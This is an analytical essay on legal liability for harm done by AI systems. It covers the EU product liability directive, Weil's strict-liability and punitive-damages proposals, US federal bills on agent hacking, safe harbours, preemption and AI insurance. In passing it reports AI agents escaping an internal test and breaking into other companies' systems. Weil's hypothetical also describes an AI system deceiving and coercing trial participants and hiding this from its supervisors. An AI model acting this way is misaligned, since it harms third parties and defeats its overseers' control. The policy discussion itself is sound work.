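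The directive also makes these things easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

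Suppose an AI agent that manages a patient's insulin pump gives a wrong dose, and the manufacturer withholds the agent's logs. Under the new rules, the patient could win without finding the error in the model. If a security defect had let a hacker in, the hacker's involvement would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the patient. The manufacturer also could not use its terms of use to avoid paying.

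But the directive would not help the payroll company or Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. ActuIA points out that the directive does not cover money an agent loses for its user. The directive also exempts open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity, and a manufacturer has a defence if it shows that it never put the product on the market.

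| | Negligence in the US | Product liability in the US | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the claimant prove carelessness? | Yes | Not under strict liability | No |
| Can a hacked company recover cleanup costs? | Usually only if its property was damaged | Usually only if its property was damaged | No |
| Does it cover an escape from an internal test? | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Can terms of use limit a customer's claim? | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |

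Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. The victim might have to seek compensation from the state instead.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 to help people and companies bring fault-based claims under national law, might have filled some of these gaps. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's breach of a duty of care had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

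The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want new liability legislation, and that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act, which allows the Commission to fine a developer, gives victims no right to damages. A hacked European company therefore has to rely on its own country's ordinary negligence law, which differs between member states.

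### Damages compared with penalties

Damages go to the victim, which is their clearest advantage over civil penalties. They can also be much larger. California's frontier AI law caps each penalty at $1 million, and medical care alone for a serious injury can cost that much. The award rises with the harm, so legislators do not have to guess in advance how much harm a breach will cause.

Private lawsuits can also reveal facts a developer would prefer to keep secret. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over evidence, a claimant can demand internal emails and test results and question employees under oath. An attorney general has similar powers but may have no time to use them. The public does not always benefit, because judges often keep commercial secrets sealed and a settlement can end the case before anyone presents the evidence in court, as one did in *Garcia*.

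These lawsuits are slow. *Garcia* took about 15 months to settle without reaching a trial, and *Raine* had been going longer than that by December 2026. Many victims will never get that far, because a family's lawyers usually work for a share of the award and so will choose cases with a sympathetic victim and a large loss. A hacked company with $200,000 in repair bills may not find a lawyer willing to sue a leading AI developer.

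Because damages require a loss, near misses cost a careless developer almost nothing. If the agents reach a hospital's network and a technician disconnects them in time, the hospital may be able to claim only a few hours of the technician's pay.

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected, which can help when each person has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. One proposed class action accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. However, federal law generally lets companies use their terms to make customers bring claims one at a time in arbitration. A state penalty is therefore often the only realistic sanction when many customers each lose a small amount.

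## Proposals to widen, condition or limit developers' liability

Under existing law, a near miss costs a developer almost nothing, while a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer can pay. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to address this, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would make developers easier to sue or prosecute. Other bills would protect developers that meet certain conditions, and several federal proposals would override state law.

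### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The law applies strict liability to such activities because it classes them as abnormally dangerous, meaning they are uncommon and can do great harm even when people are careful.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence liability pushes developers only towards well-established precautions. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so the most useful precautions may not exist yet. A developer that already follows good industry practice gains nothing under negligence from inventing a better safeguard, whereas under strict liability it would pay less in damages because the safeguard prevents accidents.

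Courts are unlikely to impose strict liability for frontier AI development on their own. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) say frontier development could conceivably count as abnormally dangerous, but point out that judges rarely add to the list of such activities and usually stop applying strict liability once a company has sold the dangerous object. Weil therefore wants legislatures to act.

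One of the three, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, has since defended negligence at length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that negligence takes better account of AI's benefits to people who never pay the developer. Weil replies that the government should reward those benefits with grants, prizes and tax credits instead of letting developers impose risks on others. Weil's approach is better if Congress funds those rewards.

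### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability alone does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company, so Weil proposes collecting damages earlier. When a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

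Suppose a $500 million safeguard would halve the risk of a catastrophe. It would reduce a developer's expected liability by at most $10 million if the developer owed only compensation, but by $1 billion if it also owed punitive damages.

Weil has a formula for dividing the money when some injuries are more closely connected to the catastrophic risk than others:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

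- S is the punitive award to one victim.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for, here $2 billion.
- C_P is the victim's own compensation, and C_T is the total expected compensation for all victims.
- E_P is the extent to which precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average across all the injuries.

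E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. If the system deceived only half of the participants, and the other half took the wrong dose because of an ordinary labelling error, preventing deception would do much more to prevent a catastrophe than correcting labels.

| Cause of injury | Victims | Compensation each | E_P | Punitive award each | Total punitive awards |
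|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by the system | 50 | $100,000 | 0.9 | $36 million | $1.8 billion |
| Labelling error | 50 | $100,000 | 0.1 | $4 million | $200 million |

The total is still $2 billion, and better labelling would not reduce it. The developer can reduce it only by lowering the catastrophic risk or preventing every injury that someone could sue over.

The result also depends on how likely the smaller harm was. C_T is an expected figure, but Weil suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. If the trial had only a one in ten chance of injuring anyone, awards of $2 billion would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the intended amount. Using the expected harm of $1 million corrects this but raises the awards to $20 billion. If the chance were one in a hundred, the awards would reach $200 billion, and a developer worth $50 billion would again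 be judgment-proof.

The plan works best when a dangerous system is likely to cause a smaller harm before a catastrophe. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that it would not work for catastrophes that come without such a warning.

### Objections to Weil's plan

A victim first has to know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman who may never learn that a criminal used an AI system to help steal her bank password. Weil expects harms from AI to be easier to trace than harms from pollution, though not perfectly traceable. This is plausible for large incidents, which attract investigators, but doubtful for small thefts.

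Developers might also focus on preventing the smaller harms that trigger lawsuits and neglect the catastrophic risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed with this concern and argued that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the smaller harms are connected to the catastrophic risk. This weighting helps only if someone can measure that connection.

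Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to improvise their estimates of the risk of catastrophe and the results to vary widely, so that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. In the clinical trial example, a jury that put the risk at 0.002 per cent would award $20 million in total, while one that put it at 2 per cent would award $20 billion.

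In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan (2024) asked whether juries could do the calculation. Weil replied that they need only be roughly right on average, because developers respond to the amount they expect to pay. He also noted that every safety policy depends on an estimate of the risk, and a jury at least knows how the system failed. Tests of the model could also help. If they showed a 1 per cent chance that a system could cause a particular disaster, and a 20 per cent chance that it would do so if able, the risk would be 0.2 per cent.

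These are good replies to the objection that juries make random errors, but juries could also err in the same direction every time. Jurors may overestimate a danger when they have just seen injured patients, or dismiss the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

The law on punitive damages is a larger obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks most victims of AI could not prove. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but not the constitutional limits on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million where compensation was $1 million, and indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming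 people outside the case, who would include almost everyone a catastrophe threatens.

Weil can point to *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. But that scheme was deliberate. The constitutional limits on punitive damages would matter less for smaller risks. Under Weil's plan, an incident that did $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would bring only $10 million in punitive damages, the same amount as the compensation. The Constitution is therefore most likely to block the largest awards, which Weil's plan has the strongest reasons to impose.

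Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection is that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society depends on them to find those risks. If a test reveals a danger, a victim's lawyer can use the results as evidence. Weil's formula partly addresses this by counting what the developer should have known as well as what it knew, but a court will struggle to decide what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

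Open models raise a further problem because a company that gives its model away earns nothing from it directly to cover claims. Weil told Filan that if one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it, a victim might sue all three, and in many states could collect the full award from any one of them. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, which the companies say strengthen defences. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of its open model. But he concedes that no court would hold Meta liable for pushing competitors to hurry by releasing its model, so open models may need direct regulation as well.

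Ramakrishnan proposes more modest changes to negligence law. If a model behaved much as a human criminal would, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Victims could also recover some purely financial losses, which might help the clients of the hacked payroll company. These changes avoid the constitutional problem and the guesswork about catastrophes, but they would not make a developer pay for harm that exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan also wants regulation that applies before harm occurs.

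### Federal bills that would widen liability

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. That would settle the question that troubled the judge in *Garcia*. The act would reach far beyond frontier models, because its definition includes any software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make or assist decisions (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025).

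The bill would let individuals and state attorneys general sue a developer under federal law. They would have to prove a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express promise about the product, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when the developer deployed it. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, claimants could prove a defective design by showing that a reasonable alternative existed, but they could also prove it in other ways. A company that deployed someone else's system would be liable for misusing it or modifying it without permission, and could ask to leave the case if the claimant could sue a solvent developer. Because the bill deals with products, it probably would not cover agents that escape from an internal test.

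A second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals with hacking. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced it at the end of September 2026. 葉 reports that it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make two groups liable in both civil and criminal cases:

- operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking
- developers who fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking, and who know or should know that their agents are able to hack.

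Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies. OpenAI built its agents to test hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability. A case over an attack like July's would depend on whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

Hawley, who chaired a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September, argued that a product's makers should be responsible if they make it "in a reckless kind of way" and it crashes a hospital's emergency room (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified that state tort law and federal consumer protection law could already hold developers accountable in civil courts, but that hacking laws often require an intent that nobody has when an agent acts on its own. He suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the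 hacking statute, and imposing strict liability for serious injuries and deaths (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

Other witnesses wanted earlier intervention. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research recommended that independent researchers work inside AI developers with the same access as employees. Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst worried about the United States falling behind China. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but victims could not enforce them in court.

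The third proposal is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' agents. Making carelessness easier to prove would not be enough for many hacked companies, however, because of the economic loss rule.

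| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Hawley and Durbin | Hawley and Murphy | Trahan |
| Possible defendants | Developers and deployers of AI systems | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers |
| Harm covered | Harm from a defective AI product | Hacking by agents | Harm that agents do to third parties |
| Latest reported step | Introduced in September 2025 | Announced in September 2026 | Discussion draft of October 2026 |

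News reports disagree about whether Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that they had, but LaCasse described the bill a day later as a plan. The CLAIM Act's sponsor belongs to the minority party in the House, and Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his own party, so none of the three proposals has an easy route to becoming law.

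### What criminal liability would add

Murphy has raised the possibility of prison for executives whose products cause damage. A company pays fines and damages with its shareholders' money, but an executive would have to serve a prison sentence himself. A manager who would approve a risky test if only the company's money were at stake might refuse if he could go to prison. The threat also works on executives of a company too poor to pay for the harm it causes.

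Everything depends on the state of mind that the offence requires.

| State of mind | What the prosecutor must prove | When a developer's agents escape from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The accused knew the facts that made the conduct criminal | Someone knew that the agents were breaking into other people's systems |
| Recklessness | The accused consciously ignored a serious and unjustified risk | Someone saw that this could happen and continued anyway |
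| Negligence | The accused should have noticed the risk | A careful person would have noticed |
| None (strict liability) | Only that the event happened | The agents broke in |

Roll Call describes the Hawley and Murphy bill as punishing reckless design, but 葉 reports the phrase "should know", which is the language of negligence. The difference could decide a prosecution over July's attack. The staff on call in June apparently did not realise that the agents might attack an outside company, so recklessness would be hard to prove. Negligence would be easier, because a prosecutor would need to show only that the staff should have realised it.

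Federal law already allows prison for negligence in some fields. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a railway supervisor who was at home when a worker on his project broke an oil pipeline and polluted an Alaskan river. He received six months in prison.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a case for strict liability offences when AI agents cause serious risks to society, by analogy with British law on chemical leaks into waterways. The paper also gives the main objection, which is that developers already try to prevent such failures, yet methods for defeating safeguards persist after more than twenty years of research. On this view, it would be unfair to convict someone who did everything possible, and fining the company would create much the same incentive.

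Criminal liability could also make incidents harder to discover. An engineer who might face prosecution has a strong reason to stay silent and hire a lawyer, so a negligence offence could deprive regulators of the reports they depend on. An offence limited to recklessness and concealment would discourage reporting less.

### Safe harbours for disclosure or certification

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed one for AI developers in the RISE Act in June 2025. PYMNTS reports that the safe harbour would cover claims over the use of AI by licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its main design specifications and a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where it fails.

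The reasoning is that a professional who knows a tool's limits can check its work and take responsibility for it. A doctor can compare a suggested dose with a reference book, for example. But if a model misreads one scan in a thousand, the doctor can't tell from a model card which one. The patient could still sue the doctor, who may have done nothing wrong.

Under California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. The original text gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Fathom, a non-profit, promoted the bill, which did not become law that year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar but narrower plan, under which certification is optional and protects developers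 only from tort claims over customers' misuse. The protection would not cover a model's escape from its developer's own test.

A good argument for certification is that a certifier can tell a developer what to do before a release and update its standards every few months. Fathom's *Do AI Developers Have a Duty to Keep* objects that under tort law, judges and juries without technical expertise decide how careful a company should have been, and only after someone is hurt. By the time of a trial, the technology may have changed so much that the ruling is of little use.

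A developer protected by the safe harbour may do only what the certificate requires. Suppose a safeguard beyond the certifier's standard costs $20 million and would prevent $60 million of expected harm from misuse. A developer that expects victims to win compensation for half of that harm would buy the safeguard to avoid $30 million in damages, but the safe harbour removes that incentive. If the developer expected victims to recover only a tenth of the harm, it would not buy the safeguard even without the safe harbour. In that case, the safe harbour would not make the product less safe, but victims would lose $6 million in compensation.

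The case for a safe harbour is strongest where lawsuits rarely succeed, as with misuse by strangers, and where the certifier is strict. Certifiers that compete for developers' business may not stay strict. A legislature could reduce that risk by making certification strong evidence of reasonable care, which a victim could still rebut.

Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would have limited frontier developers' liability for critical harms, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer that had published safety and transparency reports would have been liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

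The best argument for SB 3444 is that one lawsuit over a rare disaster could destroy a careful company whose products help millions of people. But the bill would protect developers in the cases where they already have too little incentive to prevent harm. A judgment-proof developer still stands to lose everything it owns under strict liability, whereas under the bill it would expect to pay nothing as long as it published its reports and avoided recklessness.

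### Whether federal law would displace state claims

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It matters for AI because the frontier safety statutes and nearly all tort law come from the states.

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tells officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the frontier statutes remain in force and tort claims remain available. The department could challenge a liability statute written specifically for AI, such as California's AB 316, but the order does not target ordinary negligence law, which is not specific to AI.

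In March 2026 the administration published its National AI Legislative Framework, which is covered in Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The framework asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but leave them free to enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. It would also stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. A court might read "penalise" as covering only fines and punitive damages, or compensation as well. On the broader reading, a company hacked by a criminal using an AI model could sue the criminal but not the model's developer.

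The other proposal, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that this discussion draft would override some state AI rules but let states offer stronger protection. It also contains a savings clause, which preserves other law.

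The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. The safety duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would become federal, and state attorneys general could still enforce them. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day. A 50-day breach could therefore lead to a penalty of up to $50 million, compared with up to $1 million in California if a court counts the breach as one violation.

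| Proposal | State frontier AI statutes | Tort claims |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Remain in force unless a court strikes them down | Remain |
| White House framework | Mostly displaced, if Congress agrees | General claims remain; claims over misuse by others are at risk |
| Great American AI Act | Replaced by federal duties for three years | Probably remain, but developers could contest some |

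Negligence law applies to everyone, so it does not "specifically" regulate AI development. A developer could still argue that a jury verdict on how it trained or tested a model has the same effect as a regulation. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), ruling that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked damages claims over a device that regulators had approved. The word "specifically" weakens the argument here.

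DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the sponsors' main reasons for the draft. The sponsors' best argument is that a company trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest state in effect sets the rules for everyone, including people who never voted for its legislators. This is a good reason to have one set of rules on training and testing, but a weaker reason to displace tort claims, since makers of cars and drugs have long sold nationwide under tort law that differs by state.

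Opponents argue that states respond to new dangers while Congress stalls. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn existing state protections from a floor into a ceiling. A House Democratic commission on AI also found the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Carson's criticism is persuasive because AI can change a lot in three years, and a state that discovered a new danger in testing could not legislate against it during that time.

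Weil told Filan that Congress could easily protect tort claims with a savings clause, but such clauses have not always worked. A federal car safety law had one, which stated that meeting federal standards did not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately left manufacturers a choice of safety devices. A federal AI law might similarly let developers choose how to contain their tests. To let victims challenge that choice, Congress would have to state that the federal rules are only a minimum and that a damages award does not conflict with them.

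## Insurance and compensation funds for very large losses

However easy the law makes it to sue, victims can collect only what the developer and its insurers are able to pay. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to insure "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". The warning is in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, which Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI quote in their complaint.

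Anthropic had given much the same warning in its first filing, on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company doubted insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

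Companies list almost every conceivable risk in IPO filings, because shareholders can sue over one they left out. Anthropic's warning about a worst-case AI disaster is therefore poor evidence that one is likely. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic buys insurance. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

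### What insurers sell and exclude in 2026

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the fullest account of the market. Fathom, the non-profit that promotes private certification of AI, sponsored the research, and CSIS recommends a version of Fathom's plan. This is more reason for caution about the recommendations than about the market figures.

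OpenAI reportedly has insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, less than a third of the smallest property loss that California's frontier AI law counts as catastrophic. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that companies fund to insure themselves. A captive can set money aside for victims, but the money still comes from the developer unless the captive buys coverage from outside insurers.

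Businesses that use AI can buy specialised policies, though the limits are low. Munich Re pays if a customer's AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers losses from answers the AI invents and from breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in cover if the customer's AI agents pass its safety certification.

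More than 60 insurance groups have applied to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover for a claim because an opponent's lawyer alleged that AI was used. Some insurers may never use their exclusions. AIG, for example, got permission but says it has no plans to use them.

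Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report that AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, finds that insurers have mostly not priced their exposure to AI agents. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, by Rosanes, gives the report's estimate that more than 90 per cent of this exposure may be in conventional policies. AIUC sells an alternative to those policies, so it has an interest in a high figure.

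Hugging Face has its own cyber insurance, but as a victim it could face this uncertainty too. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* points out that most such policies require the involvement of an unauthorised human or of malicious code that a human deployed. OpenAI's agents do not clearly fit either description. A hacked company might therefore be unable to recover its cleanup costs from its own insurer, and the economic loss rule might also prevent it from recovering them from the developer.

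### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer that will pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can charge careless customers more, require precautions as a condition of cover, and send inspectors. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities still adopt its model codes as law. LawAI says insurers also fund safety research, such as work on car headlights, because they profit when there are fewer accidents.

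Suppose a developer buys a $300 million policy, and its tests have a 3 per cent chance each year of causing a loss that uses up the whole policy. The insurer must charge at least $9 million a year to break even. If isolated test machines cut the chance to 1 per cent, the break-even premium falls to $3 million. The developer would save $6 million a year, so it would pay $5 million for the machines.

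A developer that judges its own risk correctly has the same reason to pay for precautions with or without insurance. Insurance helps when the developer is too optimistic, because the premium turns a possible loss into a bill due this year. An insurer that covers several developers may also learn which precautions work.

However, the insurer pays only for losses up to the policy's limit. A safeguard that does nothing about ordinary escapes but cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe from 1 to 0.5 per cent would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year. It would reduce the insurer's expected payout on a $300 million policy by only $1.5 million a year, and no insurer would offer a bigger discount than that. Such a policy can therefore push a developer to prevent frequent, moderate accidents, but gives it almost no incentive to prevent the worst ones.

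### Why insurers may fail at it

Insurers set prices from records of past losses, but few useful records exist for AI. CSIS compares a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Insurers cannot calculate a sensible average from cases that differ this much, and they have no past AI catastrophe to study. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate the losses from imagined AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. These estimates would help insurers judge how large a loss could be, but not how often to expect one.

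AI may also cause losses at many companies at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies rely on the same model and a single defect in it causes all the losses, the insurer pays $1 billion in about one year in 100 and nothing in the others. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve.

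Insurance can also make customers more careless, a problem called moral hazard. A developer insured against the damage from an AI escape has less reason to prevent one, unless the insurer can see its precautions and set the premium accordingly. Riskier companies are more eager to buy insurance, which raises premiums and drives safer companies away. Inspections reduce both problems if the inspectors have enough access and skill.

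Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers mostly failed to improve security. The insurers competed on price, enforced their requirements inconsistently and reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks. AI insurers could do better because there are few frontier developers, so they can afford to inspect each one thoroughly. But insurers that compete for developers' business may relax their demands, as auditors and certifiers might.

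### Proposals for compulsory cover

A judgment-proof developer has little reason to insure voluntarily, so the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. Insurers would then have to examine each developer's safety before covering it. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, alongside his plan for punitive damages.

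The main difficulty is that developers can buy only as much cover as insurers will sell. If Congress required $10 billion of cover and insurers offered only $300 million, the law would amount to a ban on frontier development. Some supporters might welcome a ban, but a legislature should make that decision openly. If Congress required only what insurers offered, the cover would be much too small for a catastrophe.

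Trout proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government provide cover for uninsurable AI catastrophes and charge each developer a fee based on its risk of causing one. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate that risk through surveys designed to reward honest answers, and the fees would help fund safety research.

The developer pays the fee before any disaster happens, so the fee avoids the judgment-proof problem. The $50 billion developer in the earlier example would not spend $2 billion a year to remove a 1 per cent yearly risk of a $500 billion catastrophe. It would do so if it otherwise had to pay a fee of $5 billion a year, the full expected harm.

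Trout's plan is the best of these proposals in theory, but it depends on the estimate of risk. If the surveys put the risk at 0.01 per cent, the fee would be $50 million and the developer would not take the precaution. All developers gain from low estimates, and an unusual survey method may not overcome that incentive. The government would also be promising to cover losses so large that it might struggle to pay for them.

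Other experts see no need for compulsion. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and that a specialised market will develop as one did for cyber risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Both predictions are plausible for ordinary commercial losses, but even a $5 billion policy would cover only 1 per cent of the $500 billion catastrophe.

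### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when utilities would not build nuclear reactors without limits on their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set those limits and arranged money for victims in advance. The sums below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

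| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress provides the money | No fixed amount |

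The first layer works like ordinary insurance and costs about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which owners pay only after an accident at any site has used up the first layer, so an owner in Texas would help pay for an accident in Pennsylvania.

No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. This protects owners from having to pay the full amount at once, but collecting all the money after the worst accidents would take almost seven years.

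The owner of a nuclear reactor is responsible for all claims from the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, so victims know whom to pursue. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, which leaves it with something close to strict liability, up to a cap.

The government's role has shrunk. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act promised up to $500 million in government funds per nuclear accident, on top of $60 million from private insurers. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, and they gradually replaced that promise for large reactors. Today the act commits Congress only to consider further relief. CSIS describes the federal government as backing both layers of cover, which overstates the public guarantee.

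### What was paid after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, adjusters advanced them money for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, which some families did. The insurers also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

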